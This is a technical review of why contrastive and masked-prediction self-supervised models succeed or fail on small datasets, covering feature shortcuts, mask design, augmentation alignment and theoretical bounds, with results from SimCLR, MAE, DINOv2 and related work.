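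Small datasets are often less varied, but adding variety doesn't always help a contrastive model learn useful features. Chen, Luo and Li pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs and found that using more different digits made SimCLR's features better for recognising digits but much worse for recognising objects. The added variety made the digits a more useful shortcut for telling photographs apart.

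An audio experiment separates the amount of data from its structure more clearly. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a contrastive model that matches sounds to written captions. Adding a large amount of speech to its training data raised its keyword-spotting accuracy from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its emotion-recognition accuracy from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotional or other vocal sounds left emotion recognition at 21.0%. Training on 7,442 clips of actors repeating twelve fixed sentences in different emotional tones raised it to 50.8%.

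Tonmoy attributes this to the larger set offering easier ways to match recordings with captions. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the sound of the ducks is enough to find its recording. When every actor reads the same sentences, the words help much less and the tone of voice matters. To test this, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings but replaced their 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the emotion. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs.

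This is good evidence that data volume was not the problem. But the 16 captions are close to class labels, so the fix added a form of supervision. The main test also uses actors reading fixed sentences, which favours the smaller training set. On improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

A network trained on few images for many epochs could memorise them by learning an arbitrary code for each one. Unlike a colour shortcut, such a code would not work on new images. In *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR on four of CIFAR-10's ten classes for 5,000 epochs. After about 500 epochs, the loss on held-out images began to rise. The network still pushed different held-out images apart, but it got worse at bringing two views of the same image together. Contrastive models can therefore memorise, though Rabin and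 colleagues did not test whether the features became less useful for later tasks.

A larger batch makes the task harder, but doubling it adds only one bit to the information needed to identify the matching image. Chen, Luo and Li point out that a batch would need more than a billion images before a 30-bit shortcut was no longer enough to solve the task. Batch size also affects ordinary accuracy less than early SimCLR results suggested. With a three-layer projection head and 800 epochs of training on ImageNet, they measured 71.0% accuracy at a batch size of 512 and 71.3% at 2,048.

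*Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) tested training with very small batches, replacing the negatives in each batch with targets computed from the whole dataset. The method periodically encodes all the images and finds a target vector for each one, so that the targets are well spread out. Between these updates, training pulls each image's representation towards its target. On two-dimensional biomedical images, linear-probe accuracy, averaged over small batch sizes, rose from 63.6% with SimCLR to 70.1%. On natural images it rose by only 0.1 points.

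This matters when data is scarce because large batches leave few updates per epoch. For example, 12,800 images in batches of 4,096 allow only three updates. Some poor results on small datasets may therefore come from the batch size or the number of updates. Almpanakis and Kreshuk didn't test for shortcuts, so their gains are not evidence that small batches cause them.

**Hard negatives.** A large and varied collection is more likely to contain hard negatives, images that share the shortcut feature but differ in other ways, such as two different dogs on identical grass. Robinson and colleagues found that sampling harder negatives on Trifeature improved the network's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. Lowering the temperature had the same effect. They also proved that the optimal encoder suppresses a feature shared by the partner and all the negatives,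 which explains why this can happen.

Similar negatives do not always help. When Tonmoy grouped clips with similar scenes into the same batches, emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. Small differences between the captions were still enough to identify the match. There is good evidence that hard negatives affect which features a network learns, but these experiments do not establish that small datasets fail because they lack them.

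Augmentation alters the training images, which makes some features useless for matching and gives the network more distinct images to train on. Moutakanni and colleagues separated these two effects in DINOv2 by applying the same random colour changes to every crop of a photograph. The network still trained on many differently coloured versions of each photograph, but it could reliably match crops by colour.

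This change lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet, 1.0 after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k, and 0.4 after pretraining on 142 million images. Removing the colour changes lowered accuracy much more with ImageNet pretraining, but only by about one point with 142 million images, from 84.4% to 83.5%. When the views were only crops, longer training made results worse on ImageNet but improved them on the two larger datasets. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by providing extra training samples, and that enough real images can replace them.

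Of these experiments, the DINOv2 one gives the best support for a link with dataset size, but it points to overfitting more than to a colour shortcut. As with DINO, results from DINOv2 are weak evidence about InfoNCE. DINOv2's latent-prediction task also helps. Without it, the model lost 1.9 points when the views were only fixed-scale crops, even with 142 million images. The larger datasets were also more diverse, and the models that used them were trained for longer.

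Training settings can also make augmentation seem more necessary than it is. With settings tuned for large datasets, DINOv2 scored 49.6% on ImageNet when views differed only in cropping and resizing. Changing only the learning rate raised this to 74.2%, and fully retuning the settings raised it to 78.7%. A researcher who used the same settings for every dataset size could easily mistake poor tuning for a shortage of data.

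### Remedies and their limits

Harder negatives tend to trade one feature for another, and Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification (IFM) to avoid this. IFM moves the partner's vector away from the original view and moves the negatives towards it, which weakens whatever feature the network is currently using. In the loss, this amounts to changing the similarities by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

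$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s_k^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_k^-$ the similarity to the $k$-th negative. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 at $\tau = 0.1$, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cuts the partner's relative weight from 148 to 20, so learning other features can still lower the loss noticeably. IFM averages this loss with the ordinary one to keep the features that already work.

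On Trifeature, IFM improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On lung scans, the features explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of breathing, up from 56.6%, but several other outcomes hardly changed. The modified loss did no better than the ordinary one when used alone. Zhang, Lan and colleagues object that IFM doesn't guarantee that a network keeps what it has already learned.

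Their own method trains several encoders in turn. It groups the images by the first encoder's representations, then trains the next encoder with negatives drawn only from the original view's group. If the first encoder sorted images by colour, the second has to tell apart images of similar colour. The final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders, so it retains the earlier features. Applied to CLIP, the method raised average accuracy on MMVP from 20.0% to 32.6%. MMVP tests visual details that CLIP often misses, such as which way an animal is facing.

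The method needs an extra encoder for each stage and enough images for every group to fill a batch. $N$ rounds of grouping into $K$ clusters therefore require $K^N \le M/b$, where $M$ is the number of images and $b$ the batch size. With batches of 256 and ten clusters per round, 50,000 images allow two rounds and 1.28 million allow three. A larger dataset does help here, because it contains more images that share one feature and differ in others.

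*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss itself. It treats each image as a class and rewards every direction in which the spread between images is large relative to the spread between views of one image, so the loss can reward even a weak feature if it is stable across views. In a single run of a simulation where only 2 of 18 measurements distinguished two classes, the method reached 85.3% accuracy and SimCLR reached 58.0%. In a test on diagnosing a type of leukaemia, the method classified 18 of 24 patients correctly and SimCLR classified 16, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

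Reconstruction is another possible remedy, since a network that has to reproduce an image can't rely on one identifying feature. When Chen, Luo and Li added random bits to images of handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses and reconstructs images, lost far less accuracy than the contrastive models. A reconstruction loss could therefore be added to contrastive training, but Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which this protected some features at the expense of others, and Zhang, Lan and colleagues consider the extra computation impractical for models as large as CLIP.

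## Why does masked prediction learn from few images, and what limits it?

A contrastive model can lower its loss with a few bits that identify the image, whereas a masked model must predict every hidden patch. Each image therefore gives a masked model much more to fit, which is one reason to expect masked prediction to work on small datasets.

### How much one image asks of a masked model

MAE hides 147 of the 196 patches in a 224-pixel image. Each patch has 768 colour values, so the network has to predict 147 × 768 = 112,896 numbers from one photograph. SimCLR has the network pick out the other view of the same image from 8,191 candidates, which conveys at most 13 bits.

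The count of 112,896 numbers per image overstates the information, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. One pixel of blue sky nearly determines the next. When He and colleagues replaced the 768 colour values of each patch with 96 principal components, the weighted sums that capture the most variation, linear-probe accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 72.3%, and fine-tuning accuracy from 84.9% to 84.6%. The model therefore learned nearly as well from 14,112 numbers per image, and even those aren't independent, since neighbouring patches also resemble each other.

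Each new mask gives the model a new prediction task. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁶ ways to hide 147 of an image's 196 patches, and He and colleagues argue that fresh masks act as new training samples. But the model is always predicting from the same set of 150,528 colour values, so a new mask adds no new content. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) isolates the effect of fresh masks by comparing them with a fixed mask for each image. When the images were not cropped or otherwise altered, fresh masks gave better features on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But they don't fully replace other alterations. Without random crops and flips, MAE's linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.7%, a much larger drop than in fine-tuning.

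### What one photograph can teach

Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, pretrained MAE on as few as one photograph, then fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet for 100 epochs. They used strong augmentation and stopped pretraining early because MAE easily memorises so few images. Pretraining on one photograph raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%, almost two thirds of the gain from pretraining on all 1.28 million images, which gave 83.1%. A thousand photographs did no better than one (82.2%), whether they came from one class or a thousand. Pretraining on one photograph may mainly have saved training time, since a network without pretraining reached 82.1% when trained for 300 epochs.

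The tests give very different pictures of what the network had learned:

| Pretraining method | Images | Linear probe | Fine-tuning, all labels | Fine-tuning, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.1% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| Supervised | 1,000 | 33.1% | 81.0% | 52.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 1,000 | 37.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% |
| MAE | 1,000 | 13.8% | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| C-MAE (masked views, InfoNCE) | 1,000 | 20.1% | 82.1% | 61.9% |
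| MAE | 1,280,000 | 54.5% | 83.1% | 67.5% |

After pretraining on 1,000 images, MAE's features barely separated classes, but its weights were a good starting point for fine-tuning. MoCo v3's features separated classes much better, but its weights were a worse starting point than random ones when fine-tuning used all the labels. Pretraining on the full dataset quadrupled MAE's linear-probe accuracy. Masked prediction therefore seems to need few images to prepare a network for further training, but many to learn features that identify objects. MoCo v3's poor fine-tuning result may be partly due to short training, because 100 epochs on 1,000 images is less than a tenth of one pass through ImageNet.

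Kong and Zhang's explanation is that masking teaches occlusion invariance: the encoder learns to represent an image similarly when parts of it are missing. To show the connection, they rewrite the MAE loss. Suppose the encoder $f$ keeps nearly all the information in its input. Some decoder $d'$ can then recover the hidden patches $x_h$ from their own representation, and its output can stand in for the true pixels:

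$$\lVert d(f(x_v)) - x_h\rVert^2 \approx \lVert d(f(x_v)) - d'(f(x_h))\rVert^2$$

Here $x_v$ denotes the visible patches and $d$ is the usual decoder. The right-hand side compares two views of one image, its visible and hidden parts, much as a joint-embedding method does. As expected from this account, MAE's representations of full and heavily masked images were similar, more so than those of MoCo v3 and a supervised network.

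If invariance is what matters, a different loss should be able to replace the pixel loss. Kong and Zhang kept the masks but trained with InfoNCE. Their version, C-MAE, reached 82.9% after fine-tuning, against 83.1% for MAE. Training collapsed unless they recoloured the views. They suspect that the model could match the two sets of patches by their shared colour distribution, the same shortcut that affects SimCLR.

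This result weakens the argument based on the number of predicted pixels. C-MAE predicts no pixels, yet it did about as well as MAE after fine-tuning, even with 1,000 images. Its training signal is still fairly dense, because it applies the loss to every patch. With one loss for the whole image, accuracy was 82.5% or 82.6%, so the per-patch loss added about 0.3 or 0.4 points in this test.

### Learning to look nearby

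What a network learns from one photograph is useful later only if it is also true of most photographs. For example, the network might learn that nearby patches are related. A convolutional network has this assumption built in, but a ViT can connect any two patches from the start and has to learn which connections matter.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) looked for such locality by measuring attention distance. In a supervised ViT and in MoCo v3, the early layers attended to nearby patches and the later ones to the whole image. SimMIM is a masked-prediction method that predicts pixels with a single linear layer instead of MAE's decoder. Some of its attention heads (the units within a layer that each weight the patches separately) stayed local in every layer, and the average distance shrank slightly with depth. Xie, Geng and colleagues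 suggest that this learned locality makes ViTs easier to train.

The heads in a SimMIM layer also attended to different patches, whereas those in the last three layers of MoCo v3 attended to almost the same ones. This could matter for fine-tuning, since similar heads waste part of the network. Xie, Geng and colleagues found that a supervised network whose heads were also alike located human joints more accurately after they removed two to eight of its last layers.

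*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that in MoCo v3's later layers, the attention map was nearly the same for every patch and usually traced the outline of the main object. That helps to tell images apart but makes the patches within an image hard to distinguish. Masked models keep the patches distinct, which should help with tasks such as finding objects. Detection results from He and colleagues fit this. With the same network, MAE scored 50.3 on COCO, a standard test of object detection scored out of 100, and MoCo v3 scored 47.9.

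Locality is also a limitation, because a small area of an image shows texture but often not shape. On photographs with altered textures, Park and colleagues found that MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised network did, while SimMIM relied more on texture. Fine-grained noise also hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3.

The results from these models show that masked prediction teaches local relations, but all the models were trained on the whole of ImageNet, so it is an inference that such relations explain Kong and Zhang's one-image result. The inference is plausible, and it would also explain why a thousand images gave no more benefit than one.

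Park and colleagues also trained one network on a weighted sum of the MoCo and SimMIM losses. With suitable weights, it beat either method alone on the linear probe and after fine-tuning. Its early layers behaved like SimMIM's and its later layers like MoCo's. Qi and colleagues had found that a shared network did worse than masked prediction alone on ShapeNet, but Park and colleagues' result shows that the two objectives do not always conflict.

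### What pixel error rewards

A masked model could in principle go on to learn about objects once it has learned local structure. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that pixel error gives it little reason to. Their starting point is a linear autoencoder that compresses an image $x$ into $K$ numbers and reconstructs it as $\hat{x}$. The lowest error it can reach is

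$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2=\sum_{i>K}\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along the $i$-th direction in pixel space, in order from largest to smallest. The best strategy is therefore to keep the $K$ directions with the most variance. Overall brightness varies a lot between photographs, so the autoencoder keeps it, although it says little about whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

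To find where the useful information lies, Balestriero and LeCun filtered the images in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained a supervised classifier on what remained. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the directions in which pixels varied most, which explained 90% of the variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the directions in which pixels varied least, which explained about 20%. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds and grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution.

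The order in which autoencoders learn makes this worse. They learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly, so reconstructions looked good long before the features were useful. Balestriero and LeCun suggest this is one reason MAE needs such long training. Kaiming He and colleagues saw no plateau in MAE's linear-probe accuracy even at 1,600 epochs, while MoCo v3 levelled off at 300. Comparisons that use short training schedules may therefore understate what masked prediction can learn from a given set of images.

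Even a fully trained autoencoder may not learn the best features for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction errors also matched on test images, which suggests that the reconstruction loss would not have favoured the better features even with more images of the same kind.

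These experiments used autoencoders that see the whole image. With masking, the network must predict the parts it can't see. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking could shift the representation towards useful directions, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the images had no effect. Masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but on images of Arabic digits any mask larger than a single pixel did harm.

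In MAE, the variance problem looks modest. Kaiming He and colleagues tried rescaling each patch to the same average brightness and contrast, so that large differences between patches no longer dominated the loss. Fine-tuning accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.4% and linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. Predicting only the 96 components with the most variance lowered both slightly. Both changes moved accuracy in the direction Balestriero and LeCun's argument predicts, but by no more than 1.2 points.

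### Copying from the neighbours

Masked prediction has a shortcut of its own, which is to copy or blend the colours of nearby visible pixels. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, varied the size of the hidden squares and the share of the image they covered, then measured fine-tuning accuracy on ImageNet:

| Width of hidden squares | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
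| 4 pixels | 81.9% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| 8 pixels | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| 16 pixels | 82.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| 32 pixels | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

Small squares need a high masking ratio, because otherwise most hidden pixels have a visible neighbour. With 32-pixel squares, the centre of a hidden square is far from any visible pixel even at a low ratio, and masking more of the image eventually makes the task too hard. The results in the table span only one point, but fine-tuning on all of ImageNet hides many differences between pretraining methods.

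A low reconstruction loss can be a sign that the task was too easy. In one experiment, He and colleagues hid 75% of each image's patches using one of three patterns, then measured accuracy with a linear probe. Random masks led to 73.5% accuracy. A regular grid that kept one patch in every four led to a lower training loss and sharper reconstructions, but only 66.0% accuracy, presumably because every hidden patch had a visible one beside it. Large blocks led to blurry reconstructions and 63.9% accuracy.

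*JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proposes a way to score a mask before any training. A program that assumes only that images are smooth can fill a narrow gap, but not the middle of a wide one. The score is the share of squares touching the hidden region that contain no visible patch. It is calculated over squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, with more weight given to the sizes at which photographs contain more detail. A high score means that smoothness alone can't recover much of the hidden content.

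Horizontal strips are a good test of this idea. A strip one patch tall can cover as much area as a large block and is just as continuous, but every part of it is close to something visible. Xie and Alanwar pretrained small ViTs on ImageNet-100 (about 127,000 photographs) with different mask shapes. For each shape, the encoder saw 76 of the 196 patches, and the network predicted either the latent representations, as in I-JEPA, or the pixels of 92 of the 120 hidden ones. The last two columns give linear-probe accuracy.

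| Mask shape | Unrecoverable share | Latent target | Pixel target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 0.02 | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| 12 small blocks | 0.10 | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| 4 blocks | 0.18 | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| 2 blocks | 0.26 | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| 1 block | 0.35 | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Masking strips worked about as badly as masking scattered patches, so neither the area nor the continuity of the hidden region explains the result. Accuracy stopped rising once the blocks were large. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to hidden patches being too far from any visible patch.

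Mask shape mattered much more for latent prediction, where accuracy varied by 25 points, than for pixel prediction, where it varied by 7. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the latent-prediction model supplying its own targets. If smoothness is enough to predict the hidden part, the encoder can settle on simple features, which makes its targets simple too. Pixel targets stay fixed. To test this explanation, they replaced the changing target with a frozen encoder from an earlier run. Accuracy then reached 67.3% with random masks and 68.8% with four-block masks, compared with 42.1% and 61.2% for a changing target on the same hardware.

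A model trained on video can also copy from neighboring frames. Hiding whole frames leaves large gaps in space, but the frames before and after show almost the same scene. In Xie and Alanwar's tests of latent prediction on video, with half of each clip hidden, removing whole frames gave 33.7% accuracy, and hiding the same four blocks throughout the clip gave 41.7%. Their account failed on a third kind of data, spectrograms of sound, so the score is not a general method for choosing masks.

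### Do the limits come from pixels or from MAE's design?

Many researchers attribute the limit to what the model predicts. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), for example, says that methods that predict pixels or tokens typically learn less abstract features than joint-embedding methods. Others attribute the limit to MAE's design. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that MAE's decoder is too shallow and that masking single patches makes it too easy to fill them in by copying from neighboring patches. Its redesigned model, Pixio, still predicts pixels.

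There is good evidence that the decoder's design affects linear-probe accuracy. Deepening MAE's decoder from one block to eight raised accuracy by 8 points. SimMIM has no separate decoder, and Park and colleagues found that its linear-probe accuracy was highest at a middle layer and fell towards the end, which suggests that the last layers act as a decoder. But even SimMIM's best layer scored below MoCo v3's best, so decoding in the last layers can't explain the whole gap.

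Mask shape explains some of the rest. In Xie and Alanwar's pixel experiments, masking four blocks gave accuracy 4.7 points higher than masking random patches. He and colleagues found that random masks beat blocks, but they hid 75% of the image, while Xie and Alanwar hid about 61%. When fewer patches are hidden, random masks leave more neighbours to copy from. With MAE's own recipe of random masks at 75%, Xie and Alanwar got 58.5% accuracy, only 1.3 points below their best pixel result, so MAE's masks were close to the best of those tested, at least at this scale.

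The target still made a difference when the masks were good. With the same encoder and predictor, the best latent result was 5.6 points above the best pixel result. The frozen target did better still, although its teacher had already had a full pretraining run. These are small networks with two runs per setting, and the linear probe tends to favour latent targets, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models or to fine-tuning.

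However, replacing pixels with a latent target produces higher-level features only if the mask rules out an easy prediction or the target already reflects what is in the picture. When He and colleagues trained MAE to predict visual tokens like BEiT's, it scored 71.6% on the linear probe and 85.3% after fine-tuning, no better than with rescaled pixels. When Xie and Alanwar used masks that allow copying, their latent models scored 10 to 14 points lower than their pixel models.

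## What does theory say more data can and cannot fix?

Shortcuts can lower a contrastive loss, and large but irrelevant differences between images can dominate a pixel loss. Experiments can't easily show whether enough images would fix either problem, because larger datasets usually differ in other ways too. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) study a simplified case where they can write down the best encoder exactly. In that case, more data is not enough for either family, and each also needs alterations that disturb the irrelevant features. The amount of disturbance needed differs between the two.

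### Two objectives with exact solutions

The encoders in this analysis are linear: they multiply an item $x$ by a matrix to produce $k$ numbers. For reconstruction, an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\lVert x_i-D\,E\,t(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $t$ is a random alteration. The network receives the altered item and has to restore the original. For joint embedding, an encoder $W$ minimises the distance between two views,

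$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t_1,t_2}\,\lVert W t_1(x_i)-W t_2(x_i)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[W t(x_i)\,(W t(x_i))^\top\big]=I_k$$

The constraint makes the $k$ outputs equally large and uncorrelated, which rules out collapse. It does the job that negatives do in SimCLR.

Let the rows of $X$ be the items, let $C=\frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ describe how the data varies, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance that the alterations add. If the alterations leave each item unchanged on average, the best reconstruction encoder keeps the top $k$ singular directions of $C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$, and the best joint-embedding encoder keeps the top $k$ eigenvectors of $(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$. Both encoders also rescale their inputs by $(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$.

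These formulas become simple when the data and the alterations vary along the same directions. Each direction gets a score, and the encoder keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores. If the data has variance $c$ along a direction and the alterations add variance $a$, the scores are

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+a}}\qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: }\frac{c}{c+a}$$

If both variances grow a hundredfold, the reconstruction score grows tenfold and the joint-embedding score stays the same. Reconstruction therefore favours large features, as in Balestriero and LeCun's analysis of pixel error. Joint embedding favours features of any size that the alterations barely disturb.

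### How much the augmentation must resemble the noise

Van Assel and colleagues assume that $k$ directions carry useful signal and the others carry only random noise. The noise is part of each item, like the background of a photograph, so both views of the item share it. The augmentation is

$$t(x)=x+\theta+\alpha\gamma$$

where $\theta$ is a general disturbance and $\gamma$ is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the noise. The number $\alpha$, the alignment, sets how strongly the augmentation imitates the noise. In photographs of animals, a high $\alpha$ would roughly correspond to changing the background at random.

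With unlimited data, supervised learning discards the noise for any $\alpha$. Items with the same label have different noise, so the noise doesn't help to predict the label. Self-supervised learning has no labels to reveal this. With unlimited data, it recovers the encoder it would have learned from noiseless items only if $\alpha^2$ exceeds a threshold:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{RC}}^2=\max_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\eta^2}-\frac{a_i}{\lambda_i}-1\right)\qquad\qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{JE}}^2=\max_i\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}-\frac{a_i}{\lambda_i}\right)$$

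The first threshold is for reconstruction and the second for joint embedding. Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of noise direction $i$, and $a_i$ is the variance that the general disturbance $\theta$ adds to it. The lowest-scoring signal direction has score $\eta$ under reconstruction and $\delta$ under joint embedding. A negative threshold means no alignment is needed.

If the one signal direction has variance 4, and $\theta$ adds variance 1 to the signal and none to the noise, the signal's reconstruction score is $\eta = 4/\sqrt{5}\approx 1.79$, so $\eta^2=3.2$. Its joint-embedding score is $\delta=4/5=0.8$. With noise of variance 16, the reconstruction threshold is $\alpha^2 = 16/3.2-1=4$, so $\alpha$ must exceed 2. The joint-embedding threshold is $\alpha^2=0.2/0.8=0.25$, so $\alpha$ must exceed 0.5.

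| Noise variance | Alignment needed by reconstruction | Alignment needed by joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Above 0.5 |
| 4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 16 | Above 2 | Above 0.5 |

Without alignment, the noise has a joint-embedding score of 1 in every row, higher than the signal's 0.8. The augmentation changes the signal between views but not the noise, so the noise is the better feature for matching them. This is a linear version of a shortcut, and it works even when the noise is weak. Reconstruction ignores weak noise because restoring it would reduce the error very little, but keeps strong noise because restoring it reduces the error a lot. With a single signal direction, the two thresholds always meet where the noise and the signal have equal variance.

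Both thresholds apply in the limit of unlimited data, so collecting more items of the same kind can't make up for poor alignment. If a contrastive model has learned a shortcut because its views leave the shortcut intact, this analysis gives no reason to expect a larger dataset to fix it. The analysis also doesn't imply that generative methods in particular stop improving, because either family can learn the wrong features.

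Conversely, a large enough $\alpha$ removes the noise at any sample size. But success here means matching the encoder that the same items would have produced without noise. A small dataset might still contain too few items to reveal the signal, and the thresholds don't account for that.

### Tests on digits and corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the formulas on MNIST's handwritten digits. They reduced each digit to 50 numbers, added 50 numbers of pure noise, and measured how much the noise worsened a linear probe. For supervised learning, the damage disappeared with either more samples or more alignment. Joint embedding worked even with strong noise, provided there was some minimum alignment. Reconstruction worked with almost any augmentation when the noise was weak, but failed under strong noise even with many samples and considerable alignment. Two other image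 collections and a set of gene-activity measurements gave similar results. All these encoders came from the exact formulas, so the tests provide little evidence about how deep networks behave.

For deep networks, they trained MAE, DINO and BYOL on ImageNet-100 after permanently corrupting every image. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels. The last column averages the relative falls in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as 25%.

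| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |

MAE lost about twice as much as BYOL and DINO, as the theory predicts for strong noise. But each method used its own standard alterations, and BYOL's include blurring, which may already resemble some of the corruptions. The gap could partly reflect better alignment rather than a lower threshold. BYOL also used a different type of network, and neither BYOL nor DINO uses negatives.

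Another experiment, by Van Assel and colleagues, tested SimCLR, a contrastive method, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Adding the same type of corruption to SimCLR's views improved accuracy in 54 of 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. With fairly heavy fog, for example, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. It didn't help with spatter, which can cover the object, whereas the theory assumes that signal and noise occupy separate directions. The experiment supports the need for alignment in contrastive learning, but it did not include MAE, so it can't show whether contrastive or generative methods need more of it.

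The analysis also covers only linear models, and Van Assel and colleagues leave finite datasets to future work. Its thresholds therefore can't show which family would do better with, say, 1,000 images.

### What the bounds for finite datasets leave out

Other theory does deal with finite datasets, mostly by proving an upper limit on the error of a later classifier. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) proved an early bound of this kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that the data comes from hidden classes, that two matching items are independent draws from one class, and that negatives are draws from the whole population. With one negative per pair, the average loss on two-class tasks satisfies

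$$L_{\text{later}}\le\frac{L_{\text{contrastive}}-p}{1-p}+\frac{G_M}{1-p}$$

Here $L_{\text{contrastive}}$ is the loss that the best available encoder would have on unlimited data, and $p$ is the probability that two randomly drawn items belong to the same class. The term $G_M$ covers the error from having only $M$ training examples and shrinks to zero as $M$ grows.

More data reduces the estimation error in this bound but not the probability $p$ that a negative comes from the same class as the example it is compared with, which depends on the mix of classes. With ten equally common classes, $p$ is 0.1 whether there are a thousand images or a billion. In these collisions, the loss pushes apart items that belong together, and it can be small only if the encoder maps each class to a tight cluster. Arora and colleagues also found that adding negatives beyond some point can hurt.

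Crops of one photograph are not independent draws from the class "dog". They share a particular dog, lawn and light. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, avoid the independence assumption by imagining a graph of all possible views. Two views are connected if they could come from the same image. Two very different bulldogs may then be linked through a chain of intermediate bulldogs, while few links lead from dogs to cats. A loss closely related to InfoNCE,

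$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

finds the clusters in this graph. Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image, and $x^-$ is an independent view.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that a linear probe then has a small error if the representation has more dimensions than the graph has clusters. The number of unlabelled images needed is polynomial in the network's complexity, and the number of labelled images needed is proportional to the representation's dimension. The graph covers every image that could occur, so the links need not appear in the training set. More images help the network estimate the graph, but they can't separate dogs from cats if the augmentation links the two, or join bulldogs that the augmentation leaves unconnected.

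In *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) proved generalization bounds that don't depend on the number of negatives, except for logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to that number, which seemed to imply that methods like SimCLR, with its thousands of negatives, would need far more data. The newer bounds show that this growth came from the proofs rather than from contrastive learning itself. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) tightened the results for deep networks.

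*Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (2026) considers comparisons of the form "item $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$" and shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of items. The result is useful for learning from human judgements of similarity, but it doesn't establish how many photographs SimCLR needs.

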